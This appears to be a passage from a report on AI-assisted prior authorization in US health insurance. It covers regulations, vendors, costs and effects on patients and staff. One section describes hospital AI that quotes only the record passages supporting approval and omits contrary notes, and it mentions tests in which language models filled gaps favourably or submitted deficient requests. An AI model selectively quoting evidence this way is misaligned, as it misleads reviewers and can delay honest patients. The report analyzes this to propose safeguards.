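The fair comparison is with a tired staff member searching the same record, who also misses things. Software could easily do better on average, but its mistakes may be less scattered than a person's. A program that can't read scanned letters from outside clinics will miss that evidence for every patient who has it.

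An insurer that expects software to clear the easy cases may cut its reviewers' hours, leaving them too little time for the remaining cases, which take longer. The published data can't show whether this is happening. Humana reports that urgent requests in its large contract took a median of 0 hours and an average of 9. The median probably reflects approvals, which make up 83% of the total and which software can issue at once. Insurers do not have to report separate times for denials or how long a reviewer spent on each file.

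Automation could mean longer waits for patients with sparse records. Software approves requests fastest when one health system has a patient's complete record. Patients who have just moved, who see doctors in several systems, or who could not afford regular care have less in the record for it to find. No study in this field seems to have measured how much longer they wait, and averages could easily hide the delay. Suppose 100 patients each wait three days for an answer. After automation, 80 get one immediately and the other 20 wait eight days because the clinic now handles their cases last. The median wait falls from three days to zero and the mean to 1.6 days, even though a fifth of the patients wait almost three times as long as before.

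**Some requests end without a formal denial.** Software can return a request as incomplete without human involvement, and an insurer may not count that as a denial. In their letter, the House Democrats ask CMS how many requests WISeR contractors dismiss, separately from those they refuse, and for the top five reasons. Software can also stop a request at the hospital. Duke's tool tells staff to stop when a patient fails a criterion, which is sensible if the tool is right. If it is wrong and nobody checks, the insurer never receives a request, and the patient has no denial to appeal.

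A clinic can at least challenge a formal refusal. Under WISeR, it can take the refused request to Medicare's regular claims contractor with a detailed explanation, according to the National Law Review. If that fails, the clinic can treat the patient anyway and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay. Few clinics will want to take that risk, particularly because CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a refusal can also cost them payment for associated services.

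### When hospital software writes to fit the criteria

Automation can also produce too many approvals, and patients may have to pay for those too. A hospital's AI has the insurer's approval criteria, so it can quote the sentence saying the injection failed and leave out a later one saying the knee is much better. Every quotation would be genuine, so checking them against the record would not reveal the omission.

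In the tests described earlier, language models often filled gaps in the patient's favour or submitted deficient requests. A hospital that judges its software by approval rates would encourage both behaviours. Nobody has shown that Ochsner's software does either, and a staff member who confirms each answer should catch some of these errors.

If requests start to overstate patients' need for care, insurers will probably notice. They could respond by sending more requests to nurses, in line with the earlier cost rule. With a $40 review and a 0.5% chance that a request falls short, software can approve anything under $8,000. If hospitals' AI raises that chance to 5%, the limit falls to $800, and many scans that software used to approve at once would go back to a nurse. Patients with honest requests would wait too, because the insurer can't tell which requests are overstated.

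There is no good evidence yet that insurers have tightened their reviews for this reason. KFF found that Medicare Advantage denials rose from 6.4% of requests in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, but the rate had been 7.4% in 2022, so the increase may be ordinary variation. Clinics and insurers are both buying the tools, though. Optum sells one product that helps clinics prepare and send requests and another that helps insurers review them. Becker's Payer Issues reported that the clinic product went live in January 2026, with Allina Health in Minneapolis among its first users, and that two large insurers had been testing the insurer product since late 2025.

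Humana and Ochsner may be better placed than most to avoid such a contest, because they are working on the same system and can agree on what counts as evidence. An insurer could ask for the passages that weigh against approval as well as those that support it, and check a random sample of approvals against the full record. These safeguards work only while the insurer trusts the doctors' notes. If doctors begin using AI to write notes with the criteria in mind, insurers may start asking for proof that software can't draft, such as a fresh examination or a new X-ray, which could mean another five hours of travel for someone like Curry.

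## What rules apply to an automated decision?

Federal rules let a Medicare Advantage insurer approve a request with software alone, but a doctor or another qualified clinician must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Other rules set deadlines, restrict the criteria an insurer may apply and require it to explain its refusals. Hardly any of these rules mention AI, and they apply in the same way when a nurse reviews a faxed request.

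### Deadlines, reasons and public figures

In January 2024 CMS issued its Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule (CMS-0057-F). Since January 1, 2026, the rule has required most of the insurers it covers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days (CMS, 2024). Medicare Advantage insurers previously had 14 days to answer a standard request, according to an older text of the regulations on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

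Since 2026, insurers have also had to give a specific reason for each denial, even if the clinic faxed the request, and publish figures on their decisions every year. The required figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, so they don't show how much an insurer has automated.

The seven-day limit is longer than the one business day Humana promises for most complete electronic requests. It matters mainly to patients whose requests go to a human reviewer.

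From January 1, 2027, insurers must also offer an API that handles each step from the coverage check to the reply. The reply must be an approval that states when it ends, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information.

Hospitals and doctors face much weaker requirements. For Medicare's quality programmes, they will only need to attest that they requested at least one authorization through the API in 2027.

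Many insurers will probably miss the deadline. In mid-November, *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reported on a survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, an industry body, which found that only one in ten insurers was completely ready. Most were struggling to connect their IT systems and adapt their workflows. Ochsner's chief information officer had expected the new connections to cover 50% to 60% of its authorizations right away, which now looks optimistic.

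The rule also leaves out a lot of American health insurance:

| Coverage | 72-hour and seven-day limits | Denial reasons and public figures | API from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual plans on the federally run insurance exchange | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employer plans | No | No | No |
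| Drugs, under any plan | No | No | No |

Exchange plans have separate limits of 15 days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, as CMS (2026) explained in a later proposal.

CMS left out drugs because prior authorization for them uses different processes and electronic standards. The exclusion matters at Ochsner because its best-documented AI for prior authorization handles drug requests. An older rule still gives Medicare Advantage patients some protection by requiring insurers to decide on drugs covered by Medicare Part B within 72 hours, with no extension. These are mostly drugs that a clinician administers, such as infusions.

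In April 2026 CMS proposed adding drugs to the electronic system from October 1, 2027. Infusions and other drugs covered as medical care would use the same API as operations and scans, while pharmacy prescriptions would use a separate set of standards. The proposal would also require the insurers covered by the 2024 rule to follow HL7's three guides. Another part would apply the FHIR standard to all health plans and providers that exchange prior authorizations electronically (CMS, 2026). This part would cover employer plans too, but would only regulate the format of their messages.

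### What an insurer may demand

The federal regulations in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* require a Medicare Advantage insurer to follow Medicare's national coverage policies and those of the Medicare contractor for the region. The insurer can add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them along with the evidence and reasoning behind them. If the criteria clarify a vague Medicare policy, the insurer must also show that their clinical benefits are "highly likely to outweigh" any harm, including harm from delays.

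In the knee replacement example, the insurer required an injection or 12 weeks of physiotherapy. If Medicare's policies for Louisiana did not include that condition, Humana could add it only if those policies allowed additions and good clinical evidence supported it. Otherwise, refusing a patient for having done only six weeks would break the rules, even if the software had counted the weeks correctly.

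CMS explained these requirements to insurers in a February 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. The criteria must be on a website that anyone can read for free. CMS also wrote that insurers can't use AI to "shift the coverage criteria over time".

That instruction can be hard to apply to a language model. Suppose a supplier installs a new version that applies "without lasting relief" more strictly than the old one. More patients would then fail the criterion, even though its published wording had not changed. CMS did not address this case. An insurer could catch the problem by running a few hundred old requests through the new version before switching.

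The duty to publish also weakens one of HL7's reasons for using adaptive forms, which is that an insurer can't disclose its logic. When that logic consists of medical criteria, a Medicare Advantage insurer has little justification for keeping it secret.

### Algorithms and the clinician who reviews a denial

The memo also contains CMS's clearest guidance on AI. An algorithm can assist with a coverage decision, but the insurer is still responsible for following every rule. The decision must be based on the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An algorithm that relies on a larger data set instead "would not be compliant".

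CMS's main example closely resembles the dispute in the nH Predict lawsuit. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care. When the predicted day arrives, the insurer can end the care only if it reassesses the patient and finds that they no longer meet the requirements for it. If the patient uses the fast appeal process, the insurer has to prove that ending the care is correct. The rules behind this guidance took effect in January 2024, a month after members sued Humana, so they don't settle what Humana was allowed to do before then.

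Software that quotes a patient's own record fits this guidance better than software that predicts from other patients' records.

A separate regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, applies when an insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request as not medically necessary. A physician or "other appropriate health care professional" must review the decision before the insurer issues it. The reviewer needs enough medical expertise for the case, knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria and a current licence from any US state. A doctor licensed only in Kentucky could therefore review a refusal of surgery in Louisiana.

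This provision rules out a fully automatic denial on medical grounds, but it protects only weakly against automation bias. The regulation sets no minimum review time and does not specify how much of the record the clinician must read. A doctor who skimmed the software's summary and agreed with it might satisfy the provision, although the insurer would still have to base the decision on the patient's history and notes.

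The requirement also applies only to refusals based on medical necessity. As worded, it would not stop software from refusing a request by itself for another permitted reason, such as the surgeon being outside the plan's network.

A Medicare Advantage insurer can't use a prior authorization policy until a committee led by the plan's medical director has approved it. Most of the committee's members must be practising physicians, and at least one must be independent of the insurer. The committee reviews the policies every year and must remove requirements for services that no longer warrant them. If the pilot changes how Humana judges requests, and not only how Ochsner prepares them, Humana's committee would presumably have to approve the change.

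### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, CMS announced that it would not finalise the guardrails it had proposed for AI in Medicare Advantage (CMS, 2025). *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* (Patil and Graham, 2025) reports that these would have prohibited insurers from discriminating against members when using AI. General anti-discrimination law still applies, and the 2024 memo tells insurers to check a tool for bias before they use it.

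A year later CMS removed another check. Its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) no longer requires insurers' review committees to include an expert in health equity, or to analyse each year how their policies affect disadvantaged members and publish the results. CMS counted these among "duplicative and burdensome" requirements. The published analyses were one of the few ways the public might have learned whether automation led to more refusals or longer waits for some groups.

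CMS strengthened one protection in April 2025 by amending its rule on approvals, which now clearly covers those an insurer gives while a patient is already in hospital. Once an insurer has approved care, it can't later refuse payment on the grounds that the care wasn't medically necessary, except in narrow circumstances.

In July 2026 the regulations' central requirement still required insurers to base their decisions on each patient's history, doctor's recommendations and notes. The memo on algorithms is only guidance, but its main point follows directly from that requirement.

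### State laws and Medicare Advantage

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter than the federal rules. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make that judgement. An insurer's AI must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and can't rely only on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also passed limits on AI in insurance reviews in 2025.

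Federal rules let software send a request to the back of a reviewer's queue as long as the insurer meets its deadline. But under California's law, a patient could argue that the software was "delaying" care by doing so.

But such laws mostly do not apply to Medicare Advantage. eCFR's *Medicare Advantage Program* lists a subpart on state law and federal preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. For these plans, federal standards override all state laws except those on licensing and solvency. A Louisiana law identical to SB 1120 would therefore probably not protect Humana's Medicare Advantage members in the state.

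A Louisiana law could affect other patients at Ochsner. Humana also runs a Medicaid plan in the state, and CMS lets states set shorter deadlines for Medicaid than the federal ones. The state can also regulate the policies Louisiana Blue sells to individuals and small businesses. It has much less power over health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, exempts those plans from most state insurance law.

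Federal law doesn't necessarily block every claim under state law. In the nH Predict case, the judge let members pursue claims against Humana for breach of contract and fraud. A patient may therefore be able to sue over what an insurer promised, even where a state can't regulate the insurer's software.

### Promises from insurers and employers

In June 2025, insurers pledged to meet an 80% target for real-time approvals by 2027, TechTarget reported. This is faster than the law requires.

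The target is easier to meet than it first appears because it counts only approvals. Suppose a health system sends an insurer 1,000 requests, 300 of them electronically, and the insurer approves 270 of the 300. The insurer would meet the target by approving 216 of those 270 immediately, or about 22% of all the requests. The 30 it refused or dismissed would not count, however long they took.

Insurers have reported progress on other parts of the pledge. According to Humana, by April 2026 they had announced the elimination of 11% of prior authorizations, or 6.5 million, across a range of services. They also agreed to standardise how clinics submit clinical information electronically. A patient who changes insurers can keep an existing approval for 90 days if the new plan covers an equivalent service in its network. Humana's account includes no figure for the 80% target.

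The 11% figure probably excludes some plans or services. If 6.5 million is 11%, the total was about 59 million. Medicare Advantage insurers alone made nearly 53 million decisions in 2024, and many of the companies also cover workers and Medicaid patients.

Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers made a similar promise in October 2026, agreeing to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). The pledge covers people whom CMS's 2024 rule and most state laws do not. It will do little for Humana's Medicare members, but it could let Ochsner send more patients' requests through the electronic system.

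A company's pledge doesn't give anyone the power to fine it for missing these targets. An insurer could also withdraw from the pledge if reviewing requests by hand became more profitable, but it would still have to meet the seven-day limit.

Congress could put more of this into law through the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, a bipartisan bill that would speed up electronic prior authorization in Medicare Advantage and require insurers to be more open about their decisions. The House passed an earlier version in 2022, but the Senate did not. Humana supports the bill and in 2026 was still calling on both chambers to pass it. If they don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

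Much of the bill overlaps with what CMS already requires, which may be why Humana finds it easy to support. Its main advantage would be that, once enacted, only Congress could repeal it. CMS can weaken its own rules, as it did with the equity analyses.

### How the rules apply to three requests

Suppose Humana's software approved the operation for the woman with the worn knee, whose file was complete. If a nurse later decided that the woman hadn't needed the operation, Humana could not refuse to pay for that reason. It could reopen the decision only for good cause, such as important new evidence, or if it had reliable evidence of fraud or something similar.

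That makes a wrong automatic approval hard to undo. If Ochsner's software quoted a note about the other knee and nobody noticed, the two companies might have to argue about whether an unintentional software error counts as good cause. They could settle this in advance in their contract.

Her neighbour's file did not show how long she had had physiotherapy, so the software referred her case to a person. No federal deadline applies while a staff member at Ochsner phones the physiotherapy clinic, because the deadline is counted from when the insurer receives the request. If Ochsner's software wrongly told staff not to send the request, the neighbour could ask Humana for a decision herself, even by phone, and Humana would have to give one, though few patients are likely to know this.

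If Ochsner sends the request without the patient's record, the time limit for a decision keeps running while the case waits for a clinical reviewer. In a notice to clinicians, *New rule improves the prior authorization process*, Humana warns that missing clinical information may lead to "a delayed and/or adverse decision". Humana can take up to 14 extra days in some circumstances, for example when it needs evidence from a provider outside its network that might change a denial, but it has to explain the delay to the patient in writing. If the deadline passes without an answer, she can appeal as though Humana had refused.

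Humana's software probably could not dismiss her request as incomplete either. An insurer may dismiss an invalid request, but the grounds concern matters such as who made it and how, and do not mention missing medical evidence. The insurer must still send a written notice that gives the reason for the dismissal and explains how to challenge it.

Suppose the record arrives and shows that she stopped after six weeks because the exercises hurt. Software can establish that she did fewer than 12 weeks, but a clinician must review the case before Humana denies the request. The decision has to take into account her pain and her surgeon's recommendation as well as the number of weeks. If Humana denies the request, it must send her a readable notice with the specific reasons and instructions for the standard and fast appeals.

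If the notice cites the six weeks, her surgeon can respond by explaining why she stopped. The federal rules do not require Humana to tell her that software played a part in the decision.

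## Could other health systems adopt it, and who would gain?

Other health systems could probably adopt the technology, especially those that use Epic, but a tool that works with only one insurer would save each of them fairly little. Parduhn reported that Humana is already in talks with interested systems. In early December 2026, the names of those systems, the price, the terms and the owner of the software were not public. Ownership matters because software that Humana owns may never work with rival insurers.

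The health systems that already exchange data with Humana are natural candidates. According to Humana's *Less Paperwork, More Connected Care*, about 120 health systems can use Epic's software to confirm coverage for more than 800,000 Humana Medicare Advantage members. Humana also exchanges data with Providence, a health system based in Washington state, using FHIR and HL7's guides. Humana has not said that it is talking to any of these systems about automating prior authorization, and confirming at check-in that a patient has insurance is much easier than finding a record of a failed injection in a patient's notes.

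### What a health system would need

To adopt the system, a hospital would first need compatible records software. Humana and Epic designed the authorization features that Ochsner began adopting in 2021, so another hospital that uses Epic could probably reuse much of that work. A hospital with different software would need its own version or another way to connect, such as Humana's link with athenahealth, which Pennic reported reaches more than 180,000 clinicians.

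The hospital also needs people to install and maintain the connection. In CAQH's *FHIR + Interoperability Chartbook Module*, 46% of medical providers named limited knowledge of FHIR as a top challenge, and many cited a shortage of staff or money. Insurers more often struggled to fit the new connections to their existing systems.

Insurers were well ahead in that survey, from summer 2025. Some 63% were developing the electronic connection for prior authorization, while CAQH found that only 20% of providers had begun. The provider figure seems to leave out more than 100 organisations that had not started or did not know, so overall readiness was probably lower. The two groups also had different expectations of how many authorizations they would handle through FHIR:

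| Year | Insurers' average forecast | Providers' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26% | 23% |
| 2027 | 60% | 33% |
| 2028 | 72% | 41% |

CAQH treats these answers as a rough guide, and the insurers' averages exclude those that answered "don't know". Still, the gap makes sense because many insurers must offer the connection from January 2027, while hospitals face only a token requirement to use it. Some insurers may have working connections that few clinics use, which would give Humana a reason to help hospitals with installation. In the same survey, 46% of insurers expected to offer providers technical help and training.

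Erin Weber, CAQH's chief policy and research officer, argues that the savings depend on standard digital workflows and that adding technology to broken manual processes won't produce them, according to DataSpring's *CAQH Data Highlights Revenue Cycle Readiness for New Regulations*. If a hospital receives physiotherapy records as faxes and files them as unsearchable images, the AI may not find them. Ochsner had worked on its connection with Humana for five years before the pilot, so a newcomer should expect a slower start.

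The hospital and Humana must then agree on what counts as evidence. They might disagree, for instance, about whether ten good days after an injection amount to "lasting relief". They must also settle how much of the record Humana's software may read. Humana's federal payments depend partly on its members' diagnoses, so access to more of the record could turn up diagnoses that raise those payments. A cautious hospital would want a contract that lets Humana use the data only for the request at hand.

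Such agreements may take a while. TechTarget cited a survey by Zelis, a health payments company, in which 42% of providers and 37% of insurers named prior authorization delays as a top source of friction between them. Fewer than half of each group said they work together on cost and quality data.

Hospitals also need links to outside reviewers. Becker's Hospital Review's *New Humana partnership aims to improve preauthorization in 12 states* reported that Humana's first arrangement with Cohere Health covered about 2 million members and more than 3,500 physicians. If Cohere handles a hospital's knee and back requests for Humana, those requests have to reach Cohere's system, so a link to Humana alone may not be enough.

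### Would it help with the hospital's other insurers?

Some of the work would carry over from one insurer to another. Software that can find a record of a failed injection in a patient's notes can do so for any insurer, and staff need to learn the screen only once. But each insurer has its own criteria, forms and threshold for automatic approval, and someone has to set up and test all of these.

The work should be easiest to reuse in Medicare Advantage, because all insurers in that program must follow Medicare's coverage policies. When those policies fully set out the criteria for covering a service, the questions that software answers for Humana should also work for UnitedHealthcare. Employer plans have more freedom to set their own criteria.

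Ochsner's experience is mildly encouraging. It began with Humana, and by mid-2026 the share of prior authorizations it handled electronically was nearly as high for UnitedHealthcare as for Humana, though much lower for Louisiana Blue. Ochsner's Amy Trainor told TechTarget that with federal standards, "We're not starting from scratch every time." She was talking about standards for exchanging messages, not the pilot's AI.

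A hospital would have good reason to hesitate if the software served only Humana. If each insurer had its own AI tool, the hospital would have to use a different one for each, the same problem that separate web portals create.

### Other ways to get there

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts and Tufts Medicine, a hospital group, chose an outside supplier, Humata Health, whose software compares a patient's record with Blue Cross's criteria when a Tufts doctor orders a scan. They are starting with outpatient imaging, mainly MRI, and plan to add other services. They exchange data through a regional network run by a Massachusetts nonprofit, which could make it easier for other local hospitals and insurers to join. Pennic reported that the partners aim to cut waits from days to minutes, but they have not published results yet. The deal also includes a new health plan built around Tufts's hospitals,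 which gives both sides a reason to cooperate beyond saving on paperwork.

Optum sells separate tools to hospitals and insurers. Its hospital product, Digital Auth Complete, launched with Humata and works inside the health record. Its insurer product combines AI with InterQual, Optum's own set of clinical criteria. Becker's Payer Issues reported that Optum expected the first insurer to be fully live by April 2026. A hospital could use Digital Auth Complete even if its insurers never buy the insurer product. But Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, Humana's largest competitor, which may be one reason Humana would rather develop its own arrangements with hospitals.

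R1, a company that manages billing and payment for hospitals, took a third route and bought a supplier. Hughes (2026), in *R1 drills down on AI prior authorizations with Humata buy*, reported in August that R1 had agreed to acquire Humata for an undisclosed price and would build its technology into R1's billing platform. By October, Pennic described the purchase as complete. Hospitals that already use R1 could then get automated authorization without signing another contract. Humata was meant to serve both Tufts and Blue Cross, but it now belongs to a company whose business is getting hospitals paid, so Blue Cross may want to check the software's evidence more carefully.

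Epic could make some of these products unnecessary. Its August tool only checks whether a service needs approval, but it works with several insurers through one standard connection, and Epic is helping health systems across the country install it. Epic's Ryan Bohochik told Axios that the industry was becoming able to "remove humans out of the prior authorization request process". If Epic extends the tool to find evidence and submit requests, a hospital that already uses Epic would have little reason to install a separate tool for Humana's patients. The pilot might already run on Epic's AI, in which case Humana's talks with other systems would mostly be about switching on features and agreeing on criteria.

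### How many hours would a hospital save?

CAQH (2026) estimates that each electronic request saves 15 minutes, which gives a rough idea of the potential gain. CAQH's average cost per transaction can't be used to price one authorization because it covers everything from insurance checks to bills.

A hypothetical health system makes 100,000 prior authorization requests a year, 15,000 of them to Humana. It raises its electronic share from 30%, Ochsner's recent figure for Humana, to the 80% that Ochsner hopes to reach. Its staff time costs $30 an hour, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

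| | Humana only | All insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Additional electronic requests | 7,500 | 50,000 |
| Hours saved at 15 minutes each | 1,875 | 12,500 |
| Equivalent full-time jobs | 1 | 7 |
| Value of the time | $56,000 | $375,000 |

With only Humana connected, the health system saves about one employee's time. If installation cost $300,000, the system would take more than five years to pay for itself, even with no running costs. With all insurers connected, it would take less than a year, although each connection would add to the cost. The savings would be smaller if staff currently use web portals instead of fax, because portals are probably faster.

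These figures only cover the change of format. AI could save more time by searching the record, which shortened Ochsner's infusion drug reviews by about 17 minutes. But the two savings can't simply be added together. Even software that removed all of the work would save only about 2,500 hours on those 7,500 Humana requests, based on the American Medical Association survey's average of about 20 minutes per request. A health system that makes mostly complicated requests could save more.

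Estimates of national savings are also modest. CAQH estimates that fully electronic prior authorization could save $461 million a year, about 0.6% of the $75.3 billion the medical industry spends on administrative transactions. In *Saving billions with more automation*, Southwick (2026) reported a much lower figure from Weber, $50 million to $60 million. It is unclear why the two figures differ. Even the higher one is less than a twentieth of the $10 billion Weber expects automating insurance checks to save, and those checks are far more common.

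Optum's John Kontor, by contrast, told Becker's Payer Issues that the country wastes "billions of dollars every year" on this process. Both could be right, because CAQH measures what the industry would save by changing how it sends requests, while most of the cost may lie in preparing and reviewing them. AI is supposed to shorten those tasks, so CAQH's number is a poor estimate of the most the pilot could save.

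### What the insurer and the patient would gain

Humana saves money when software approves a request that a nurse would otherwise have reviewed. If this happened 5 million times a year, at $40 a review, Humana would save $200 million. Five million is about a third of the requests it would receive if its 7 million Medicare Advantage members needed approvals at the 2024 rate.

Easier approvals could also raise Humana's spending on care, because fewer patients might give up on operations and scans while waiting for approval. An increase equal to one sixth of 1% of its premiums would cancel the whole $200 million. Some of that care might prevent expensive hospital stays later, but those savings are uncertain.

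This is a reason to doubt that Humana wants every request to go through easily. Humana may still gain overall, because doctors are more likely to stay in an insurer's network if it is easy to deal with, and Medicare Advantage members can change plans every year.

Patients would gain mainly from shorter waits. If automation took two days off each of the 7,500 Humana requests in the example, patients would wait 15,000 fewer days in total, while the hospital would save one employee's time. Weber told Southwick that the effect on patients is "really significant" even though the financial savings are small.

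Not all of those days would matter. A patient whose knee replacement is six weeks away gains only peace of mind if approval comes on Monday instead of Wednesday. For someone with cancer, approval two days earlier could mean earlier treatment. Trainor gave the example of a patient who is diagnosed with cancer and can have a port, a device for delivering drugs into a vein, put in the next day. That would also require an open appointment.

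Patients probably won't get much of the savings. A hospital could spend its share on care or use it to cover a deficit, and Humana could add benefits or keep the money. Medicare Advantage members would benefit financially only if competition pushed Humana to share its savings with them.

Some hospitals could also gain less than others. A small rural hospital with few Humana patients would spread the cost of installation over fewer requests, and may have nobody who knows FHIR. Weber told Southwick that concerns about such organisations being left behind are understandable, but expected digital tools to become cheaper.

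### What happens to the staff who do this work now?

Companies tend to describe automation as a way to give clinicians more time with patients, as Ochsner Health did when it announced its drug tool. The announcement is evidence of what Ochsner intends, but not of what happened to anyone's job.

Nurses and pharmacists can move to other clinical work fairly easily, but clerks can't, so their jobs are at greater risk, especially if they work only on prior authorization. Bohochik's phrase about removing humans from the process describes that risk more directly than Ochsner's announcement does.

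The hospital could save 12,500 hours without laying off seven clerks. It could leave posts empty when people quit, move clerks to scheduling or billing, or use the time to clear a backlog. The software may also leave much of the job unchanged, as Ochsner's infusion results suggested. Someone would still have to phone the physiotherapy clinic about the neighbour's missing record. The remaining clerks would spend more of their day making such calls and disputing refusals, work that takes more skill and may deserve better pay.

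The insurer's nurses could lose more of their work than the hospital's. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, automatic approval cut reviewers' hours by about half. Humana could use the time saved for longer reviews of hard cases or employ fewer reviewers, and its choice would affect patients as well as nurses.

### Is it better to drop the requirement?

If an insurer approves nearly every request for a service, it could stop requiring prior authorization for it. Nobody would then have to search the record, send a form or wait for an answer, and the hospital would need no software. This would save more than automation could. Humana accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it promised to remove a third of its outpatient authorization requirements.

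Automation makes low-value prior authorization requirements cheaper for insurers to keep. Suppose doctors order 1,000 scans at $400 each and the insurer refuses 2% of them, saving $8,000. If a human review costs $40, reviewing every request costs $40,000, and the insurer loses money on the requirement. If software costs $1 per request, approves 900 requests and leaves the other 100 to a reviewer, the total falls to $5,000, and the insurer gains $3,000 by keeping the requirement. Clinic staff then spend 5 minutes on each request instead of 20, but they would spend no time on requests if the insurer dropped the requirement.

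| | All reviewed by hand | Software approves 900 | No requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's review costs | $40,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Saved on refused scans | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Insurer's net result | −$32,000 | +$3,000 | $0 |
| Clinic staff time | 333 hours | 83 hours | 0 hours |

An insurer that reviews by hand loses money on this requirement and should drop it. Once software does most of the reviewing, the insurer makes a small profit by keeping it, while the clinic still spends 83 hours on requests that are nearly always approved. Insurers could also add requirements if reviews become cheaper, as the government did with WISeR. KFF Health News reported that officials announced that trial days after insurers promised to use prior authorization less.

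Insurers reply that a high approval rate doesn't make a requirement useless, because doctors may not order a scan they expect the insurer to refuse. The table leaves out this effect, which could be large. If the requirement discouraged just 80 unnecessary scans, the insurer would save another $32,000 and even review by hand would break even. Medicare's savings on ambulance trips suggest that requirements can reduce spending substantially. But requirements can also discourage scans that patients need, and we can't tell from approval rates alone whether the discouraged scans were necessary.

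Humana's other answer is to keep reviewing expensive, risky treatment and to exempt trusted doctors through its planned gold card programme. Review makes more sense for a knee replacement than for a routine scan, because an unnecessary operation can injure the patient.

An insurer could test whether prior authorization deters doctors from ordering scans by dropping the requirement in some regions for a year and comparing the number ordered there with the number elsewhere. The health systems now talking to Humana could ask for a contract term that applies when the software approves almost every request for a service over a year. Humana would then have to remove the requirement for that service or produce evidence that it prevents unnecessary care.
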